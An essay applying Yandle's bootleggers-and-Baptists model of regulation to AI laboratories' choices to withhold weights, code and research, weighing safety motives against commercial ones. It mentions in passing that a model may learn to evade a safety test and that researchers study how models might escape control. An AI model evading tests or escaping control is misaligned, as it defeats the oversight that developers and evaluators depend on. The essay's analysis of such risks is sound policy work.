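# The bootleggers-and-Baptists model applied to AI labs' decisions to withhold research and models

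## What AI laboratories publish, what they withhold, and who wants it withheld

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide, model by model, how much of their work to share with outsiders. A safety researcher at one of these companies may ask it to withhold a model because he fears misuse, and a product manager may ask for the same thing because he fears that competitors will copy it. If the company agrees, outsiders cannot easily tell whose request settled the decision, or whether either request would have been enough alone.

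The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance in 1983 after two groups that supported American laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited when their legal competitors had to close for the day. In Yandle's model, a restriction lasts when it has backers of both kinds. In the AI version, a Baptist argues for withholding research on moral or public-interest grounds, and a bootlegger profits when the company withholds it. Calling a commercial team a bootlegger does not imply wrongdoing, since a team that wants to protect its product breaks no law and need not be hiding anything.

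Both groups may want publication restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit or refuse the release of research outputs. How much this helps safety or profit depends first on which output the company withholds.

### What a project can release

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021 and describes a typical machine learning project. Researchers train a model with some change to a familiar method, measure it on standard tests and write up the result in a short paper. They also have the code, the trained model and sometimes a new dataset. The model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers (there may be billions) that set how strongly its parts connect. A company that sells or studies large models will usually also have a detailed record of the training and the results of its safety tests, which it can publish or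 withhold.

| Output | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper | Understand the method, check the argument, try to rebuild the model |
| Code | Repeat the training or the tests, given enough computing power |
| Dataset | Train another model on the same material, or search it for bias and private data |
| Weights | Run and alter the model without its maker |
| Training details (settings, logs, configuration) | Skip much of the trial and error that the maker paid for |
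| Safety evaluations | Judge the model's dangers and weaknesses without having the model |

Papers, code and model weights give their recipients very different amounts of power. Someone who has only the paper must still do most of the work. Code shortens that work, but training a large model can take many weeks and a great deal of money. Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that the field therefore came to expect developers of large models to upload the weights as well. Shevlane also points out that weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which anyone with the right computer can use. A user who has them can retrain the model until its safety features are gone, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

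Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts what developers can release into three groups by use: access to the model itself, components that help others analyse its risks, and components that help others replicate it. Developers may withhold the replication components, she writes, "for competition, IP [intellectual property], and misuse reasons". She does not rank the commercial reasons against the safety reason, and an outsider who notices that a training recipe is missing usually cannot tell which of them explains it.

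One would expect Baptists and bootleggers to disagree about publishing safety evaluations, since someone worried about a model's dangers has good reason to want the findings known. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the material laboratories guard as intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. All the people who described the talks were anonymous, and the talks were still going on. The overlap is plausible, though, because a description of how a model learned to evade a test may also show how the company trained it.

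Calling a model "open" obscures some of these differences. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, but the Open Source Initiative counts it as open-source only if its makers also give sufficiently detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. These are shares of downloads, so popular new models from a few developers could change them substantially even if the typical developer's practices stayed the same. They do show that a company can release a model without disclosing its training data.

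### Why open publication was the norm

Machine learning grew up as an academic field that rewarded publication. Conference papers brought researchers status, jobs and promotion, in corporate laboratories as well as universities. As Shevlane describes it, nobody owns the ideas in a paper once it appears, and its authors can demand only a citation from later users. Researchers could still seek patents, but few did. In return, they could all build on one another's results, and reviewers looked kindly on papers with links to code and models. Reviewers checked whether a model performed as claimed, but nobody had the job of considering risks to society, such as who else might use it.

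Academics could build careers on citations, but it is less obvious why companies published so much. Google had 178 papers at NeurIPS 2020, one of the field's main conferences, more than any university, and Microsoft had 95. Shevlane offers five possible explanations but says he has no strong answer. Laboratories that publish may bring prestige, keep experts on hand for product teams to consult, and produce models that end up in products. Company leaders may simply care about advancing AI. Or companies may have been waiting for AI to be commercially valuable, and would turn less academic when it was. If this last explanation is right, companies would have become less open around the time of their first big products even if no one had raised a safety concern, which matters a great deal for any later argument about their motives.

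OpenAI promised more openness than most labs when it started as a non-profit in December 2015. It announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) quoted the passage the same day and interpreted it as a response to companies that published papers but let commercial interests guide their research.

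The norm of openness was never equally strong for every kind of output. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. While 84% thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model. A majority, 59%, supported some review before publication for work that might have an adverse impact. Only 17% of the people contacted took part, and those interested in governance may have been more likely to reply, but the gap between 84% and 22% is too wide to be explained by who replied. It suggests that a laboratory could withhold its weights with little damage to its professional standing, whereas secrecy about methods would have offended most researchers. The weights are also what a company would most want to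 keep if it hoped to sell access to the model.

Sharing code and data became more common, at least among researchers who kept submitting papers. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Over part of the same period, access to the most powerful models became more restricted. Solaiman traced releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that restricted access became more common after GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, especially for large companies' larger models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the change to OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, and reports that the company and much of the industry kept weights closed and training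 procedures secret from then on. Meta was the prominent exception, sharing Llama's code in 2023 and giving its weights to approved applicants.

The two trends are compatible, because a count of conference papers leaves out any model that its maker never wrote up for a conference. But a missing company paper was not necessarily withheld. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers declined after 2020, and suggests that companies were turning to cheaper and quicker outlets than conferences. If so, some of the decline is unrelated to safety or secrecy.

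### The forms of restraint

The mildest form of withholding is delay, where the company still publishes everything, but later. Delay improves safety by giving the company time to test the model and others time to prepare defences. Delaying a paper also gives the company a head start over rivals who would have used the method, but delaying a product postpones its revenue.

Staged release means publishing successively larger versions of a model and watching for misuse between stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. This is safer because early problems come from a weaker model, and the developer can stop before releasing the strongest one. The developer earns little direct revenue, since anyone can eventually download the weights for free, but it gets publicity and some months of exclusive access to its best version. The method also depends on keeping the unreleased versions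 secure. Solaiman recalls that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, first offered its model only through a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it queries. The developer can limit harm by setting rules, monitoring use, cutting off people who break the rules and withdrawing an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It can also charge for each query without giving rivals the weights. Safety and commercial interests fit together more closely here than in any other arrangement, and Shevlane says that both commercial factors and concern about misuse lay behind GPT-3's API. But a company can also charge for access while barely monitoring its users, which brings in revenue with little safety benefit. Shevlane remarks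 in his dissertation that a few other companies offered API access to similar models, probably with fewer resources for monitoring.

A company can also publish a paper or a model but leave out particular details. This makes imitation harder for competitors, which protects revenue, and may slow down people who would build a harmful version. It is a crude safety measure, because no choice of details to omit will stop malicious users without also stopping well-meaning ones. Shevlane gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers worried about offensive outputs, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had a fully working model, and the rest could not generate any text. Outsiders can also discover some omitted details, as they did when they worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by sending queries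 through the API.

Finally, the company may release nothing. Google announced the image generator Imagen but kept it internal, and DeepMind did the same with the language model Gopher. This prevents outsiders from misusing the model, unless they steal it, but also from studying it. The company gives up sales, though it may be able to earn from the model indirectly by using it in its own products or research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a fair objection to treating non-release as the safest choice by definition, because a dangerous model can cause harm while the company's own staff run it.

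### The two groups inside a laboratory

The Baptists in these disputes are mainly safety and policy researchers, who study how people might misuse a model or how it might escape control. The bootleggers are mainly commercial teams, and often the company as a whole, whose income depends on having something competitors lack. Neither group always wants restraint, since safety researchers generally want safety findings published and commercial teams want to release products. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety by releasing models too soon. In such cases the profit motive works against restraint, so the two groups don't form an alliance.

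Sorting the reasons for withholding into two groups does not sort people the same way, because one person can have both kinds of reason. A researcher who owns shares in the company and sincerely fears misuse has both a financial and a safety reason to want a model withheld, and may not know which weighed more. Someone who believes the most careful laboratory should also lead the field has a safety reason for wanting it to make money.

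OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, expresses that belief explicitly. OpenAI wrote that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how society fares, and that it expected to need substantial resources. The Charter also contains one of the earliest public statements, perhaps the first, in which a leading laboratory gave safety as a reason to publish less. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

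The date makes the sentence more credible. In 2018 OpenAI had no product to protect and had not yet announced its move away from pure non-profit status, so it gave the safety reason before it had much commercial reason to withhold research. A sceptic can reply that a laboratory expecting to need substantial resources could have foreseen the commercial reason. OpenAI's current principles do not settle the matter, because none of the five that Altman (2026) sets out in *Our principles* deals with publishing research.

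Whether Yandle's model fits the laboratories therefore depends on the particular decision. Did both Baptists and bootleggers want the restraint when the company chose it? If so, what did the company withhold, or keep withholding, that it would have released if only one group had asked? And in which cases does the model wrongly suggest a coalition, because one motive was enough or because release was more profitable?

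## How the bootleggers-and-Baptists model works

Yandle wrote about laws, so his model needs some adjustment to explain a laboratory's own decisions. The model grew out of a puzzle he met as a government economist after joining the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, where he reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies. As an academic, he had collected examples of rules that cost a great deal and achieved little. One made petrochemical plants cut emissions from every stack by the same percentage, although a target for the whole plant would have controlled emissions equally well for much less money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) recalls believing that regulators mainly needed to learn some economics.

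Talking to them changed his mind. Many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the expensive rules, and some feared the Council would get rid of them. If the rules had simply been mistakes, the firms that paid for them should have supported the Council.

Yandle stopped assuming that regulators were trying to minimise costs to society, and asked how a rule affected regulators. A uniform rule leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce. A regulator who takes account of the industries in a legislator's district also avoids political trouble. He concluded that firms and workers wanted regulators to protect them from competition, new technology, and losses that threaten profits and jobs. A carefully written rule could provide this protection while the public believed that the rule served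 only the public interest.

The Sunday closing laws that gave the model its name suited Baptists and bootleggers, and they also suited regulators because they were easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances worked best when the public was seriously concerned about something, such as alcohol, and the "solution" also moved money from one group to another. The concern can be genuine. Drinking may do great harm, and a ban on Sunday sales may reduce that harm even though bootleggers also profit.

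### Why rules last and when they end

Yandle treated regulation as something people trade in a political market. Those who want a rule create the demand, and legislators and agencies supply it. An existing rule has usually survived a fight, so its supporters must think it was worth the effort of winning it. They will also fight to keep it, so he expected wholesale deregulation to be rare. A reformer could more easily cut paperwork, because this saves regulators and firms money and leaves the protection in place.

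Bigger reforms need a shock. On the demand side, new technology may make a protected business obsolete, or people may move away from where the protected firms operate. Wages, energy prices or other costs may change in ways the firms did not foresee when they asked for the rule. Voters may also learn that a rule costs them more than it gives them. Yandle's clearest example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Regulation protected its wired network but barred it from newer lines of business, and microwave links, computers and satellites eventually made those lines more attractive than the protected one. A restriction can therefore lose support because the bootleggers have found a better way to make money, even if the Baptists care as much as ever.

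The supply of regulation depends on how agencies and legislatures work. Lawyers at an agency will tend to bring cases against a certain industry if doing so can improve their career earnings. Yandle, who was helping to run the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote the article, also cites a study of the Commission by Faith, Leavens and Tollison. The Commission was less likely to act against companies with headquarters in the districts of congressmen who sat on its oversight committees.

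### A footnote to Stigler and Peltzman

Economists already had theories that explained regulation with little reference to good intentions. An older public-interest theory held that governments regulate to correct market failures, but capture theorists argued that industries tend to gain control of the agencies meant to restrain them. Many groups would like to capture a regulator, but most fail. In 1971, George Stigler offered a way to predict which groups would succeed. He argued that small, well-organised groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large, scattered ones. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that even the winners do not get everything they want, because politicians need votes as well as money and have to balance competing demands.

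Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, calls his own model a "footnote" to this work. The model adds a role for moral argument. Politicians who sell favours to the best-organised bidder need the Baptists because they also have to explain their votes in public. A politician can't say that she closed the bars to help bootleggers, but she can repeat what the churches said about families and drink. Yandle thought that neither money nor moral argument would succeed without the other.

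The more exact claim in the 1999 article is that durable social regulation, which covers matters such as health, safety and the environment, comes about when both groups demand it. The Baptists give the public reasons for the regulation, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. The word "durable" makes the claim more plausible, since it allows for laws that pass in a burst of public feeling and soon disappear. It also makes the claim harder to refute, because Yandle does not say how long a law has to last. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* makes a weaker claim, concluding that if one group had to act alone, the bootleggers would probably do better than the Baptists. On that reading, each group makes regulation more likely, but neither is strictly necessary.

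Yandle also claims that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care more about the principle behind it. A ban on selling alcohol on Sundays helps the bootlegger, but a ban on drinking it would take away his customers, although some Baptists might prefer it. This claim is the most useful part of the model because an observer can check it. If several versions of a rule would serve the moral aim about equally well, the bootleggers should push for the one that hurts their competitors most.

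For the same reason, Yandle expects established firms to prefer rules that prescribe a particular technology, especially if they own the patent on it. Under a performance standard, which sets a target and leaves the method to each firm, the advantage goes to whichever firm finds the cheapest method. He also expects established firms to favor stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and "grandfather clauses" that exempt existing businesses. Many economists favor taxes on emissions, but Yandle could think of no firm that had lobbied to pay more tax.

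Finally, bootleggers can rely on Baptists to monitor enforcement. Churchgoers who object to Sunday drinking will report a bar that opens on a Sunday without being paid to, which helps bootleggers who can't easily report it themselves. Environmental groups that sue over technical breaches of a federal law can likewise protect the established firms that the law favours. This help presumably has limits, since Baptists will watch for breaches that offend them and may not notice a change that only affects the bootleggers' profits.

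### Scrubbers and owls

Yandle picks the Clean Air Act of 1977 as the best example from the 1970s. Burning coal releases sulphur, and a power plant can reduce this pollution either by buying low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, a costly device that cleans the exhaust gases. Congress required scrubbers on all new coal-fired plants, even those that burned low-sulphur coal, rather than limiting emissions and letting each plant choose its method. A plant that has to pay for a scrubber anyway has much less reason to pay extra for low-sulphur coal, so the law helped mines in the eastern United States, whose coal was high in sulphur. Groups tied to those mines celebrated, and so did most environmental groups. The law hurt western miners of low-sulphur coal and people who paid electricity bills.

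Yandle adds that even some lovers of clean air had no reason to celebrate. He does not explain why at this point, but his remarks about new and old plants suggest an answer. By making new plants more expensive, the law gave owners an incentive to keep older, dirtier ones running.

The scrubber rule fits the claim about details well. A wish for clean air explains why Congress would limit sulphur, but not why it would make plants that burn low-sulphur coal buy scrubbers. The interests of eastern coal producers do explain that. But Yandle's 1983 article also contains a rival explanation. Regulators like rules that are easy to enforce, and an inspector can check whether a plant has a scrubber more easily than he can check what it burned last month. A reader commenting at Econlib (2014) raised the same doubt about alcohol, suggesting that governments may restrict selling instead of drinking because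 of enforcement costs. Both explanations can be true, but then a rule's odd details are weaker evidence for either.

The second case began in the early 1990s, when courts and regulators barred logging on millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber became scarce and its price rose, which benefited companies that owned forests. Yandle quotes a 1992 Wall Street Journal report about one of them, Weyerhaeuser. The company had restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with the rules, while the restrictions on federal land covered more than five million acres. It earned $86.6 million in the first quarter, up 81% from a year earlier.

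Weyerhaeuser also employed wildlife biologists to search for owl habitat, though not on its own timberland. Here the bootlegger was doing some of the Baptists' monitoring for them. A company that profits when a rule applies to other people's land has an incentive to help find more land that the rule covers.

The earnings figures show that Weyerhaeuser gained from the restrictions, but not that its support helped bring them about. Some of the restrictions followed from court decisions, and judges do not depend on campaign contributions the way legislators do. A firm may profit from a rule that the Baptists would have won without its help. Yandle's model explains a rule only if the firm's support helped the rule pass or last, and the owl case is less convincing on this point than the scrubber case.

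### Paying the Baptists

In economics, a rent is profit above the competitive level that a firm earns because something keeps its rivals out. Rent-seeking means spending money on politics to get a rent. A rent-seeking bootlegger can do his own lobbying or pay the Baptists to do it, and Yandle's first article did not work out how a bootlegger should choose.

Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, models mathematically how large a subsidy bootleggers should give Baptists, who lobby because they believe in the rule. His main result is that the best subsidy is greater than zero unless certain conditions hold. The money buys what he calls a "moral smoke screen", which makes a controversial rule politically easier to support.

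A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows the logic. Suppose that a Sunday closing law would be worth *V* dollars to a bootlegger, and that *p*(*s*) is the probability that it passes if he gives the churches *s* dollars. He chooses *s* to make this as large as possible:

*p*(*s*) × *V* − *s*

The first dollar is worth giving if it raises his expected profit by more than a dollar, which means *p*′(0) × *V* must be greater than 1. If the law is worth $1 million to him, and $10,000 for the churches' leaflets would raise its chances of passing from 40% to 43%, he spends $10,000 and gains $30,000 on average. He should keep giving until one more dollar brings back only a dollar. In this simple version, he should give nothing if the law is worth little to him, if the churches would respond by raising less money themselves, or if voters are likely to find out and stop trusting the churches.

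Shogren thinks existing estimates of rent-seeking may be too low, because if the bootleggers' money goes through the Baptists, an observer will see only Baptists campaigning for the public good. This worry is reasonable, but it also makes the model harder to disprove, since whenever nobody can find a bootlegger, the model's defenders can say that his money may just be well hidden.

A subsidy is only one possible relationship between the two groups. Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, described four in their 2014 book *Bootleggers & Baptists*. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists cause economic losses* and the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) summarise them in nearly the same words.

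| Mode | What the two groups do | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | Bootleggers use the Baptists' arguments themselves | Corn growers and the ethanol subsidy |
| Non-cooperative | Both pursue the same goal separately | Timber companies and environmentalists in the owl dispute |
| Cooperative | Bootleggers directly support Baptist groups | The subsidy in Shogren's model |
| Coordinated | Politicians organise both groups into a coalition | The Affordable Care Act |

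Yandle told the corn growers' story in 1999. Members of Congress from oil-producing areas were attacking a tax subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn. The National Corn Growers Association responded by promoting ethanol as a remedy for global warming, and the subsidy survived. The covert mode is in tension with the claim that durable rules need two distinct groups, because a firm that can make the moral argument well enough by itself needs a separate group of Baptists only if the public doesn't believe the firm.

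The book's example of coordination is the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010. According to Carolina Journal, Smith and Yandle argue that President Obama kept reshaping the plan to win support from health companies while criticising big business in public. More generally, they argue that the vaguer a reform's aims are, the more room bootleggers have to write the details. Most people could agree on wider coverage and lower costs, but those aims left open who would be paid and how much.

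The non-cooperative mode matters most for interpreting evidence because the two groups need not meet, exchange money or even like each other. An investigator who finds no contact between them has therefore not ruled out a coalition. The Cato Institute, which published the book, quotes its conclusion that everyone is part bootlegger and part Baptist.

### Tests of the model

Arkansas provides what Horpedahl (2021) calls an "almost literal" example. Its counties can ban the sale of alcohol, and people who live in a dry county often buy their drink just across the border. Shops there lose customers if the dry county legalises sales, so their owners are in the bootlegger's position even though their trade is legal. Horpedahl's *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* examines the finance reports that campaigns in county elections must file. Liquor stores in neighbouring counties and churches often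 appeared on the same side. The stores provided most of the funding, while the churches gave some money and helped in other ways.

The two groups divided the labour this way because the local churches could not afford lawyers. According to the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*, opponents of legal sales did best by keeping the question off the ballot, usually through legal challenges to the signatures on a petition. Governing reports that petitioners needed signatures from 38% of voters, so a successful challenge could end the campaign. Horpedahl traces the first identifiable coalition to 2008 in Sharp County, where opponents set up two separate committees.

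The sums grew when the whole state voted on legal alcohol sales in 2014. Opponents raised more than $1.7 million, according to Washington Post figures cited in i360Gov's *Why Arkansas liquor stores are pouring money into a ballot measure*. One association of liquor sellers near a dry county gave over $500,000 of that. The measure failed, according to Axios' *Arkansas' alcohol rules, explained* (2022).

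Arkansas law makes campaigns name their donors, so the liquor stores' payments are on record, which avoids much of the problem of hidden money that Shogren identified. It is less clear how much their money mattered, because the reports don't show how the elections would have gone if the churches had campaigned alone. Horpedahl also presents Arkansas as a case that clearly fits the model, so it doesn't test the model as a random selection of laws would. Looking only for companies that profit from a restriction would also miss those that would profit from lifting it, such as Walmart and the state's large grocery chains, which Governing lists among the supporters of legal sales.

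McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, tried to test the model statistically across the American economy. They start from the idea that openly selfish lobbying is risky because the public may find out and object. Moral cover reduces that risk, and it should be easier to find for rules about health or the environment than for rules about prices or banking. If so, lobbying should affect "social" regulation more than "economic" regulation.

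They matched lobbying and campaign spending in 29 industries with a database of federal rules, using the years 1998 to 2012 for lobbying. The database counts the restrictions that each agency has issued and estimates how likely the agency's rules are to concern a given industry. The researchers then sorted the agencies into social and economic ones, following an existing classification, and estimated an equation of this form:

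ln(regulation) = *a* + *b*₀ × social + *b*₁ × growth in lobbying + *b*₂ × (social × growth in lobbying) + controls

"Social" is 1 for a social agency and 0 for an economic one, and growth in lobbying is the previous year's change in the logarithm of an industry's cumulative lobbying spending. The key coefficient, *b*₂, measures the difference in response between the two kinds of regulation. It was between 0.18 and 0.22 in five versions of the equation. When campaign contributions replaced lobbying, it was between 0.04 and 0.05. All these estimates were statistically significant and had the sign the researchers expected.

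But the size of *b*₂ overstates the support for Yandle's model. In the version with the most controls, *b*₁ is about −0.13 and *b*₂ is 0.22. If an industry's cumulative lobbying grew by 10%, social regulation was about 0.9% higher than it would have been without that growth, and economic regulation was about 1.2% lower. More than half of the gap therefore comes from lower economic regulation. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that firms were lobbying to escape it. That is a sensible explanation, but firms can fight off regulation without help from Baptists.

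The researchers also admit that the causation may run the other way, since a threat of new rules can make an industry lobby harder. They reply that their argument about risk would still partly hold. That may be true, but the argument that moral cover helps firms *obtain* rules would not. The researchers also don't observe any Baptists directly. They infer their presence from the type of agency, and their group of social agencies includes the Surface Transportation Board, which deals with railway rates. The results are consistent with Yandle's model, but they would probably look much the same if firms had lobbied on social rules for reasons unrelated to moral cover.

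### Does the model fit everything?

Yandle remarked in 1999 that once someone explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to "come out of the woodwork". Consumer groups that want the government to approve new medicines cautiously help the companies whose medicines already have approval. Environmental groups that oppose easier entry for new insecticides help the makers of old ones, which are sometimes more dangerous. Yandle intended this as a sign of the theory's power, but it can as easily be a sign of weakness. Almost any rule makes somebody richer and has a defender who appeals to the public good, so an observer who looks for both will usually find them.

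Yandle's colleagues had this worry early on. In Boudreaux and Meiners' *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), a volume in his honour, Richard McKenzie recalls the daily coffees at Clemson University where they argued over new ideas. He writes that many of those present asked what was wrong with an argument that seemed "too neat and settled".

In *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Lee argues that the model gets laws against "price gouging" wrong. Many places have these laws, which forbid charging very high prices after a natural disaster. Local shopkeepers would probably lose by them, because although the laws may keep out sellers from elsewhere, they also hold down the shopkeepers' own prices. The laws don't need an organised group of moral campaigners either, because voters detest price gougers and politicians know that they could lose the next election by seeming soft. Smith and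 Yandle had compared moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to a sailboat without a breeze, but Lee answers that voters' anger can be enough to move politicians.

If the two groups have to be identifiable and their support has to matter, price-gouging laws are a real exception to the model, and the claim that durable rules need both groups is too strong. Lee's example doesn't refute the weaker claim that a rule has better prospects with both kinds of support. Someone could make these laws fit the model by counting all angry voters as Baptists and searching harder for a shopkeeper who gained, but then no law could ever count against it.

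Yandle and other defenders can reply that the model predicts which form a rule will take, as well as who will benefit from it. Shamoun and Yandle (2016), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in the Garden of Good and Evil*, use it to explain why interest groups have asked for rules that prescribe a method when performance standards or economic incentives were available. Dudley, who once directed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, applies it to attempts at repeal. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), she observes that companies generally say they favour less regulation, yet coalitions often resist the removal of particular rules. This behaviour first puzzled Yandle at the Council, and a theory in which firms merely dislike regulation would not predict it. Dudley also argues that government institutions can strengthen or weaken such coalitions. But she describes the phenomenon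 as universal, which is close to the critics' complaint.

The reply about details works only where the two motives would lead to different rules and someone identifies the difference before looking at the result. Most of the famous cases fail this test because Yandle already knew their outcomes when he chose them. His original example at least shows what a failed prediction would look like. The model would have been wrong if the Baptists had won a lasting ban on Sunday drinking over the bootleggers' objections.

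## Applying the model to a company's own decision

When an AI laboratory withholds a model, the same company makes the rule, follows it and profits from it. A Sunday closing law, by contrast, needed legislators to pass it and churchgoers to report the bars that broke it, while the profit from the extra sales went to bootleggers.

| Role | Sunday closing | A laboratory's own restraint |
|---|---|---|
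| Makes the rule | State legislators | The laboratory's leadership |
| Has to obey it | Legal liquor sellers | The laboratory itself |
| Enforces it | Police, with help from churchgoers | Staff, journalists and researchers elsewhere |
| Source of the rent | Sunday sales that legal sellers lose | Slower imitators and revenue from an API |

A company's leadership is an awkward substitute for a legislator because it is also responsible for the company's profits. Shevlane discusses the criticism that controlled access gives developers too much power, especially when they have a commercial interest in selling AI services. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets access to what. Those bodies would then act as the legislator, and Yandle's original model would need less adjustment.

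Yandle's politicians had to explain their votes, so they needed the Baptists. A company usually needs no moral reason to keep a trade secret, but having one helps if secrecy would otherwise offend people the company depends on, such as the researchers it hopes to recruit. Zhang and colleagues' survey suggested that researchers object more to secret methods than to closed weights, so a safety reason should be more useful to a company when it withholds methods than when it withholds weights.

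No public authority enforces a laboratory's own promises, but employees can protest or resign, journalists can report what they find, and researchers elsewhere can criticise. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of activism, suggests that outside pressure can be enough to make firms restrain themselves when no regulator is active, because they want to prevent or end a boycott.

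The chemical industry's experience was less encouraging. After toxic gas from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the industry's American association started Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental commitments that every member had to accept. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined whether such a programme could work when nobody punished members who ignored it. They concluded that opportunism can defeat even a powerful programme, and that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the programmes that work rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law, and the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

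Outsiders can easily check whether a company has put its weights online, but not whether it monitors its API for misuse as closely as it promised. In Yandle's story, the Baptists' vigilance protected the bootleggers' trade. A lab's commercial team doesn't need that help because the company will guard valuable weights for its own sake. Outsiders need to enforce the promises that cost the company money, such as monitoring users or publishing test results.

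### Withholding does not bind rivals

The main difference from Sunday closing laws is that those laws restricted the bootlegger's competitors, while a laboratory that withholds its work restricts only itself. A laboratory that closes its model while a rival gives away a similar one is like a bootlegger who stops selling on Sundays while the bars stay open. Weyerhaeuser would likewise have lost money if the logging restrictions protecting the spotted owl had covered only its own land.

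The economist Thomas Lyon raises the same difficulty in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), an article about companies that cut pollution more than the law requires. Regulation can protect a firm by forcing its rivals to spend more, so it is puzzling that a firm would volunteer to raise its own costs.

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) shows that a firm profits from raising its competitors' costs if the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and it can be profitable even if no rival goes out of business. A mandatory product standard can raise rivals' costs while adding almost nothing to the costs of a firm that already meets it.

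In Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, the same approach gives the size of the price rise in a competitive market:

Δ*p* = Δ*MC* / (1 + *d*/*s*)

Here Δ*MC* is the average increase in the cost of supplying one more unit, weighted by market share, and *d* and *s* are how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful laboratory answers half of all queries, its rivals answer the other half, and *d* and *s* are equal. A new safety rule costs the careful laboratory 1 cent a query, because it already has most of the equipment, and costs its rivals 10 cents. The average increase is 5.5 cents, so the price rises by 2.75 cents and the careful laboratory gains 1.75 cents on each query it answers. If it takes the same precautions alone, the average increase is only 0.5 cents, so the price rises by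 0.25 cents and the laboratory loses 0.75 cents a query.

Withholding raises some rivals' costs even without a law. A competitor that would have copied a published method must pay for its own trial and error, but one that already has an equally good model pays nothing extra. Salop and colleagues note that raising rivals' costs is profitable under the same conditions whether a firm does it privately or through government. Krattenmaker and Salop, who proposed a test for unfair exclusion in antitrust cases, would also ask whether the higher costs let the excluding firm raise its prices. A laboratory with a secret training recipe may slow its imitators and still be unable to charge more if several others sell comparable models.

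The Baptists have the same problem, because closing one bar does little to reduce drinking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 paper that models open-weight release, cites Kapoor and colleagues' argument that the risk of an open model depends on what people can already do with its substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that an open release adds to that from existing alternatives. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, one lab's restraint prevents little harm.

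Even a short delay can help if somebody uses the time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes work by Arora, Telang and Xu on how long to keep a software flaw secret so that the software's maker can repair it. Delaying a model likewise does little for safety if nobody prepares for its release, though the company still gets its head start.

Both groups therefore have a reason to want a rule that binds every laboratory. The Baptists want it because their restraint achieves little alone, and the bootleggers want it because that restraint loses them customers.

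### What a laboratory gains by acting alone

Secrecy is the most direct gain and needs no cooperation from rivals. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2014) reviews surveys of how firms protect their inventions and finds that firms generally rely more on secrecy and being first than on patents. In a 2008 American survey, 67% of firms that did research and development rated trade secrets as somewhat or very important, compared with 41% for utility patents, which protect how an invention works.

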